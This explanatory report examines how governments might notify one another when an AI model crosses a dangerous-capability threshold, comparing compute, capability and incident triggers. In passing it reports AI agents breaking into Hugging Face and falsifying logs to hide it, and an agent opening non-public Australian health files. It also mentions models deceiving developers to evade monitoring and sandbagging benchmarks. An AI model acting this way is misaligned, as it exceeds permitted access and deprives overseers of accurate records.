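# Notifying foreign governments when an AI model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold

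## What is a capability-threshold notification?

A capability-threshold notification is a message in which one government tells another that an artificial intelligence (AI) model built on its own territory has become able to do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. An agreement between the two governments would require this message, or *notice*, once a model reached a stated level of ability, the *capability threshold*. The idea is still a proposal. As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but no public text extends it to capabilities.

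The proposal combines two older practices. AI companies have published thresholds of dangerous capability at which they promise to take extra precautions, and rival states have long exchanged information about their armed forces to avoid wars neither wants.

### Frontier models and how companies test them

The notifications concern *frontier models*, general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from a British government document and notes that the frontier moves as models improve. A model can therefore drop out of the category when newer models surpass it.

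Training starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips run huge quantities of text and other data through the network and adjust the weights until the model predicts the next fragment well. Developers then improve the model by training it further on chosen examples, people's ratings of its answers, and programming or mathematics problems whose solutions software can check. The finished model is a file, and anyone with a copy can run or retrain it, which is why companies worry so much about theft.

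A model has no clear point at which it is finished, though. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules for handling dangerous models, says that advances in reasoning let OpenAI unlock new abilities with less training than before, and so release better models more often.

Developers have to test an AI model to find out what it can do, because its abilities aren't programmed in from a list. A test of what it can do in a dangerous field is called a *capability evaluation*. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes the possible tests, from the most informative to the most practical. To find out whether a model could coach a beginner through making a biological weapon, the ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment, give a control group everything except the model, and count who succeeded. Nobody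 can run that experiment, because success would mean a released weapon. A laboratory study could instead have volunteers attempt the hardest steps with a harmless organism, but that costs money and takes a long time. Most actual evaluations cost far less. They use tasks easier than the real one, on the reasoning that a model that fails the easier task will also fail the real one, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous.

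A test's result also depends on the effort put into *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, further training, tools or more computation at the time of use. *Scaffolding* is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or a plan of work. A model that looks harmless when asked a single question may do much better with a command line, a notepad and forty attempts. OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds it can get and with a variant of the model that hardly ever refuses, but it still treats the result of any one round as a lower bound on what people might get out of the model later.

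### What a threshold looks like

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, with tools attached, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

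OpenAI's obligations depend on the level. It must have strong safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and during development for a Critical one, whether or not it plans to release it. In the 2025 text, OpenAI also commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

The Critical definition contains no number, and it is unclear how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" system must be. OpenAI's safety staff look at the test scores and then judge based on all the evidence, so two honest panels could disagree about a borderline model.

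OpenAI has already applied the wording. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further evaluations had persuaded the company that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI credits that model with helping to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The wording may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to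 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven companies followed, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research group that tests AI models, compares the twelve as they stood in December 2025:

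| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability, internal or external | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 |

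Three of the twelve companies set no capability threshold that a notice could refer to, and only seven commit to full elicitation. None of the twelve is Chinese. The companies that do set thresholds mostly cover the same dangers (biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research) but define the thresholds differently. OpenAI's High level for biology covers help to novices with known threats. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR read, which Anthropic has since replaced, had a separate level for help to state weapons programmes. Microsoft grades models on four steps from low to critical, while xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores. Two governments that wanted to exchange notices would therefore have to agree on a threshold of their own rather than simply refer to the companies' documents.

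### If-then commitments, and a new "then"

All these frameworks rest to some degree on *if-then commitments*. Under such a commitment, if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or even development until they are. In one example from the Carnegie Endowment primer, the "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

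The commitment also has political appeal, because people who expect models with dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them never can both sign it. It requires little of the sceptics beyond the testing. The same kind of commitment could attract governments that disagree about how close the danger is.

An agreement to notify would add a new "then" to the same "if": if a model built in country A can do X, then A's government tells B's government within a set number of days. A developer can carry out the usual safeguards itself and can usually undo them. If it locks a model down and later learns that its tests were misleading, it can unlock the model, having lost some weeks of sales, but a government cannot take back a notice once a rival's military has read it. Because the tests are rough, developers also like to act when results suggest that a capability is near. That caution does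 little harm when it only leads to extra safeguards, but with notices, it would lead governments to report capabilities that their models did not yet have.

### Other possible triggers

An agreement could also use a trigger other than capability. Under a *compute threshold*, duties begin once training uses more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". A *risk threshold* is the highest acceptable likelihood of a given level of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An *incident trigger* requires notification after something harmful or unauthorised has happened.

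Koessler and colleagues treat compute as a very rough proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. A developer can measure compute easily and early, but it is a poor measure of danger. Risk matters most, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. They therefore recommend using compute as a first filter, basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and using judgements about acceptable risk to help set those thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes capability thresholds as a workable compromise for similar reasons. However, this advice is about when a company should apply safeguards, and the same thresholds may not suit notifications between rival governments.

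### Confidence-building measures

Diplomats would class a notice as a *confidence-building measure*, an arrangement between states, such as an exchange of information, meant to reduce misjudgement rather than limit arms. During and after the Cold War, governments set up direct lines between capitals for nuclear crises, exchanged data on troop movements, and invited foreign observers to exercises that might otherwise have looked like preparations for an attack. Such measures can be informal and voluntary, and a state can drop them more easily than a treaty, so governments that distrust each other can start with small ones.

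In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on which measures would suit AI, with participants from companies, governments, universities and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, set out the proposals:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing of incidents
- published cards that describe a model's uses, limits and test results
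- marks and records that show where AI-made content came from
- joint red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour
- table-top exercises, in which officials rehearse a crisis
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

They do not include a notice that a model has crossed a threshold. The closest item is incident sharing, but the participants could not settle what would count as an incident. They suggested separating new and dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design a synthetic biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse. A capability notice would cover the dangerous ability before anyone had misused it.

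The participants acknowledged the limits of their list. A hotline is of little use if the other side doesn't answer. The Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Outsiders have trouble checking published cards, and Shoker and colleagues warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do.

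AI also fits the Cold War pattern awkwardly. A government that builds a missile knows that it has one and roughly how far it flies, and a rival's satellites can photograph the silo. But private companies build most frontier models, and the workshop's participants noted that officials may struggle to give assurances abroad about capabilities they do not know exist at home. The company may not know either until it has tested the model. Satellite images of a data centre would not show that a model had learned to break into a power grid.

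### From the end of training to a notice abroad

For example, an agreement might require country A to notify its rival, country B, if a company in A has a model that meets a cyber threshold worded like OpenAI's Critical level.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. The model can do everything the threshold describes, but nobody knows it yet. A copy saved during training may already have had the ability in February. The *discovery lag* is the time between a model gaining a capability and someone establishing that it has it. During this lag, the notification agreement has no effect because nobody has anything to report. In cases of *late discovery*, the notice arrives after the company has used the model internally for months, or after thieves have copied it.

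In April the company must decide what to test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from sealed-off research machines to everyday use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. The duty to notify begins only when a test produces a finding, so a less scrupulous firm, or one whose lawyers have noticed this, might postpone the cyber tests. B would then hear nothing, just as it would if the model were harmless.

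Suppose the company does test, and the model scores above the preset warning level on automated evaluations. Experts then spend three weeks testing it against well-defended practice networks, and it breaks into four out of ten. With better scaffolding, it breaks into seven. It is unclear whether that counts as "many". With *uncertain tests* like these, the company can honestly say only that it cannot rule out a crossing. OpenAI was in that position with Astra for the 25 days between its two announcements. The agreement could ask for a *provisional notice* at this point, which a government sends when it cannot rule out a crossing but has not yet confirmed one, or it could let B wait.

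In May the company's decision-makers receive the test results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews such results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The imaginary company's leaders accept that their model has crossed the threshold, and they tell A's government. Something similar happened with Astra. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). An agreement between states could hardly rely on companies to volunteer this information. A's government may also want its own *AI security institute*, a government body that tests advanced models, to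 repeat the tests. Examples include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

A's foreign ministry sends the notice on 10 June, 101 days after training ended. Officials in B will want to know who determined that the model crossed the threshold. The *certifier* is the person or body whose finding counts under the agreement, and so far both candidates, the company and the institute, are from A. The company gains customers from a reputation for powerful models, and the institute works for A, which is B's rival. With *a certifier nobody trusts*, B's officials cannot tell whether A is warning them or boasting.

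## What must governments and developers already report?

A capability notice would depend on the US–China channel for AI incidents and the domestic rules that require developers to report certain things. Both already exist in some form. The domestic rules matter because a government can't pass on what its companies have not told it.

### How the United States and China agreed on a channel

The United States and China had tried to talk about AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, with a White House technology director and a State Department envoy leading the American side and a regional department of the foreign ministry leading the Chinese side. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic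 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to who staffed it.

The current attempt dates from President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he and Xi agreed there that their governments should hold talks on AI, and this time trade and finance officials took charge. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported that China's commerce ministry described the AI part of the meeting as a first dialogue within the existing trade consultations.

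Bessent told journalists afterwards that the United States had proposed a mutual notification system. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), citing the German broadcaster DW, reports that the notices would cover AI "incidents" or situations that threatened national security. A model that could shut down a power grid but had never tried would hardly be an incident, but it might well count as such a situation.

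The summit text was narrower. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council published its own version the next day, which used "AI incidents" instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Neither version includes the word "situations" from Bessent's earlier remark. That may mean little, because the remark has come through translation, but the published wording gives no basis for expecting a notice about a capability.

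The two governments did not quite agree on the name either. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference would hardly matter in an emergency call, but a capability threshold would depend almost entirely on its wording, and negotiators would have to agree on much harder terms than this one.

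Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The alerts are therefore agreed, at least in principle, but the testing exchange is an American expectation. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing among its subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). For capability notices, the testing exchange would be more useful than the alerts, because officials can't interpret another country's finding without knowing how that country tests.

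Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The main AI result that Bessent announced was about weapons. He told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, pointed out that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned preventing AI's security risks and keeping the technology under human control, but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The missing written commitment is a reason to put any duty to notify in writing.

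The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing for it within the trade consultations. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave only the month. As of early December, there was no public report that the round had taken place.

### What the channel leaves undefined

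The White House text sets no date for the channel to open and does not specify which incidents justify using it or what information each side must share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) observed at the time. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. The published text also sets no deadline for sending an alert and places no duty on companies.

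Specialists have suggested quite different events that might trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

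The choice of trigger would have mattered in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs, apparently to hide what they had done. Triolo's trigger would probably have required Washington to tell Beijing, because agents had entered a system without permission. Chan's probably would not have, unless the damage was much worse than reported. The break-in was certainly unexpected behaviour during research, but Sisson was classifying incidents rather than proposing that the two governments tell each other about all of them.

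All these suggestions begin with something that has happened. None would have produced an alert in August about Astra's possible Critical rating.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria for an alert and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. His argument, cited by EconoTimes, uses Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model. The problem would be worse for capability notices, because officials can at least examine the damaged system after an incident, whereas a notice about Astra would have described a file on an American company's computers.

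Staffing is a more practical gap. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in the existing AI security institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The officials now leading the talks are the ones who negotiate tariffs. They are senior, can reach their presidents quickly, and have other reasons to keep meeting. But they could not judge whether a model that broke into seven of ten practice networks had crossed a threshold, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

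Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA. He did think dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure. Triolo's condition is that both governments require their major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically before the two sides agree on which reports to share with each other.

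### What developers must tell their own governments

Some of those domestic rules exist already. The table gives the main duties in the European Union, two American states and China.

| Rule | What triggers the report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | A general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer knows that it will | European Commission |
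| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53, incidents | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour case |
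| California, SB 53, internal use | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures of 2025 | A network security incident above a set severity | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other operators | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace authority |
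| China, rules on algorithms and generative AI | A public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Filing within ten working days of starting the service, plus a security assessment | Cyberspace authorities |

The European duty to notify under Article 52 looks most like the one this proposal needs, because in law it depends on capability. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition is hard to apply in practice, Article 51 adds the presumption based on compute. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel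 of independent scientists.

The European notice can come early because the threshold is based on training compute. Developers reserve chips months ahead, so they usually know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. In the imaginary case of countries A and B, B heard about the model 101 days after training. Under a rule like Article 52, the Commission could hear about it before training ended. But it would learn little except that a company was building one of the largest models in the world, and it might learn nothing about whether the model could attack a power grid.

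California's SB 53 comes at the problem from the other end. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

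Only the last can occur without harm, and it concerns what a model has done rather than what it could do. New York's RAISE Act, modelled on California's law, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but its reporting requirement is also triggered by an incident.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send California's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could include a capability finding about a model that nobody outside the company has used. But if OpenAI had sent summaries at the end of June and the end of September, both of its announcements about Astra would have come between them.

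The EU has a comparable route through its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code agree to give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including its evaluations, around the time they put the model on the European market. They also agree to report incidents by fixed deadlines, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. If a company kept a dangerous model for internal use, the release report could be due much later.

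Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to share their safety test results with the federal government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and OpenAI shared information about Astra with the White House voluntarily. The lack of a federal reporting duty is a problem for capability notices because the federal government would have to send them.

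China's incident deadlines are by far the shortest in the table, but they come from cybersecurity law. That law requires the operator of the affected network to report, and the operator may not be the company whose model caused the incident. The filing rules for generative AI do apply to developers, but authorities use them mainly to control what a public service may tell its users. Neither set of rules requires anyone to report a dangerous capability merely because it has been discovered.

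### Could the reports go abroad?

The EU has thought more than the others about sharing reports with foreign governments. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the Union under an arrangement that adequately protects it. A European authority could therefore, in principle, pass on a developer's notice. Doing so would mean handing over the company's trade secrets, so sharing with a rival country would be hardest.

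California's law allows its emergency office and attorney general to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. The two offices must weigh trade secrets and national security when they share a report. The obvious route for a California report to reach the Chinese government would be through the federal government, but no public text on the US–China channel requires the federal government to forward it. New York's financial regulator isn't a party to the channel either.

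Chinese rules from 2021 forbid people and organisations that look for security flaws from giving undisclosed ones to anyone abroad except the maker of the product. A list of such flaws may be the best evidence that a model has a serious cyber capability, like the Linux flaws that GPT-6 Cyber helped to exploit. A Chinese laboratory with a similar result could tell its own government, but it could not simply send the list to an American institute as proof. The two governments could still agree on a notice that left out the flaws, though it would be less credible.

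Most countries are further behind. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses public information and 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. A Beijing research institute led the work, with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment also found particularly clear gaps in cross-border exchange of risk information and in joint exercises. It covers the period up to the end of August 2026, before the US–China announcement, and the organisers ask readers not to treat it as a ranking.

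That assessment defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as injury, disruption of infrastructure or loss of property, so a newly discovered capability would not qualify. The World Internet Conference, however, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent are among the contributors. They were not speaking for their companies, and the thresholds are meant for safeguards before deployment, but their involvement is some evidence that Chinese specialists would recognise the concept of a capability threshold.

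### The Medicare case

In one case, news of an AI incident took 84 days to reach a foreign government. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a system run by the Australian government. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

The system was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which holds data on Australia's public health insurance. According to EconoTimes, the agent entered the system during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached records tied to individual patients or clients. Australian officials later described the incident as a breach of a government health data portal.

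OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out, depending on which day in August it did so, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell Canberra. Even on the earliest possible date, slightly more than half of the delay may well have passed before anybody at the company knew there was something to report.

Legal deadlines would have shortened only the second part. An Australian law like California's would have given OpenAI 15 days from discovery, a deadline it would have met if it learned of the intrusion on or after 26 August. A law like New York's, which allows 72 hours, would have required a report by 3 September at the latest, a week or more sooner. Neither would have made OpenAI look at its logs in June, because a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to discover things sooner. A law could address that by requiring developers to monitor their agents.

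The actual laws would have helped Australia even less. None of the laws in the table requires a developer to inform a foreign government, and California's definition of an incident probably did not apply on the reported facts, since nobody was hurt. The US–China channel would not have helped either, because Australia is not part of it. OpenAI told Canberra directly, so no government had to decide whether to pass on embarrassing news, and Australia is an American ally. The 84 days could easily have been longer if the news had needed to pass through two bureaucracies to reach a rival.

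The 84 days is not a reliable estimate for capability notices, however, because it comes from a single case and the two delays have different causes. An intrusion happens on a particular day, leaves traces in at least one computer system, and has a victim who may notice it independently. A capability leaves no such traces until someone uses or tests it. But developers look for dangerous capabilities on purpose, with tests planned around a model's release, whereas this intrusion was an accident in an exercise. A capability could therefore be discovered faster than the Medicare breach was, or much more slowly.

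The starting date is also harder to find. Investigators could work out in August that the agent had entered the Australian system on 18 June, but testing the finished model would not show them on which day in June it had first become able to do so, unless the company had kept copies of the model saved during its development.

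## Is measured capability a better trigger than training compute or an actual incident?

Measured capability identifies dangerous models better than training compute does, but a government learns of it later and a rival government can hardly check it. Compute is generally easier to check. An incident is the easiest trigger to agree on, but it applies only after something has gone wrong. The most promising design uses compute to decide which models a company must test, and the test results to decide whether to notify foreign governments. It would still miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train.

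| Question | Training compute | Measured capability | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| How closely does it track danger? | Loosely, and more loosely as training methods change | Most closely, if the tests are good | Closely, but only for dangers that have already shown themselves |
| How early does it apply? | Weeks before training starts | After training, once somebody tests the model | After the event |
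| Can an outsider check it? | Partly, from chips, electricity use and cloud records | Hardly, without access to the model | Often, if the victim is abroad |
| How can a country or company evade it? | By dividing the work, or with methods that save compute | By testing late, badly or not at all | By keeping quiet, or by not looking |
| How soon does it go out of date? | Within a few years, if the number is fixed | Slowly, though the tests need replacing | Slowly |

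### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute. It starts from *scaling laws*, the regular relationships measured between the computation used in training and a model's *loss*, which is roughly how badly it predicts text. More compute means lower loss, lower loss usually brings more ability, and a more able model can do more damage in the wrong hands. A compute threshold is also hard to cheat. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without weakening it much otherwise, but cutting compute to stay under a threshold normally produces a weaker model, which there is less need to notify other governments about.

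Compute's other advantages are mostly practical. A company can calculate training compute cheaply and before training starts. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using a rental price they admit is optimistic. Thresholds that high exempt most university groups and small firms. A cloud company can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data, whereas a serious capability test requires access to the model.

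*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, lists much the same advantages and also treats compute as only a first filter.

The biggest advantage of using training compute to trigger a notice is probably the timing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines when a company would know that a model will pass a threshold. Three to twelve months before training, while planning its data centres, the company has only a vague idea. Small trial runs a few weeks before training give it a better estimate, and it can be confident once it commits the chips. The study recommends a first notification at about that point, typically three to four weeks before training, then a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final.

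The imaginary company in country A finished training on 1 March. If the run took three months, A's government would have heard about it in early November, about seven months before it notified B on 10 June. But nobody could have tested the model in November.

### Counting the operations

There are two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the size of the model and of its training data:

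Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of *tokens*, or fragments of text, the model processes in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives an estimate of about 3.8 × 10^25 training operations. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts and gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple estimate is only about 6% too low. By either estimate, Llama's training compute is about four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the 10^26 in California's law.

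The second method starts from the hardware. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of close to 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so training usually achieves 20% to 60% of that maximum. At 40%, Meta's cluster would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A cluster of 100,000 of these chips, the size xAI reached in Memphis in July 2024, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

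A rival government could do this second calculation itself. It might learn the number of chips from satellite images, electricity use, customs records or the company's own publicity. This would give only an upper limit, because the rival could not easily tell whether the chips were training one model, training several or serving customers. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when the thresholds under discussion are a factor of ten apart.

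### Why compute is a poor guide to danger

A government can use training compute to predict a model's loss, loss to predict its abilities, and abilities to predict its danger, but each prediction is imprecise, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. Some abilities also appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. That explanation is not very reassuring for cyberattacks, because an exploit is useless until it fully works, so the danger could still appear suddenly.

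Better algorithms cause a slower but larger problem for compute thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites research finding that, for language models, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that first takes 10^26 operations would take only 10^25 after thirty months, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 would by then miss many models as capable as those it originally covered. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips, an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama.

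A developer can also take capability from an existing model. In *distillation*, a new model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Under Erben and colleagues' proposed counting rules, the developer would have to count the compute used to generate those outputs, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen material, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the original model was below the compute threshold, the fine-tuned one will almost certainly be below it too.

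Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces whatever worked, has made training compute even harder to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only *pre-training*, the first and largest phase, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much compute. DeepSeek then spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on later training. The EU's rule counts later training too, so a government following it and one following Heim and Koessler could disagree in good faith about whether the same model had crossed the threshold.

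OpenAI's 2025 models show that training compute can be a misleading guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs, concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. A ranking by compute would therefore have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 as more capable. For GPT-5, OpenAI had concentrated on the training that comes after pre-training. Previous GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern.

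Compute still matters. Epoch AI counted only the final training run, and thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total once its experiments are included. It also expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale up the later training. Even so, Epoch AI finds that capabilities began to improve faster roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which is also when the link between training compute and capability weakened.

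Users can also add ability by letting a model work longer on each problem or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that uses more computation when answering. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold gap would take a model from California's threshold to well below the EU's. According to the same paper, no existing compute threshold imposes a duty based on computation during use.

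Outsiders also have less information about training compute than the case for a compute trigger implies. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 operations, it used benchmark scores to find candidates, and the developers of several had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. There appears to be no public compute figure for Astra either. A government can demand the figure from a company on its own territory, but a rival government may have to guess it from the model's performance. This undermines the reason for using compute, which was supposed to be an easily measured substitute for performance.

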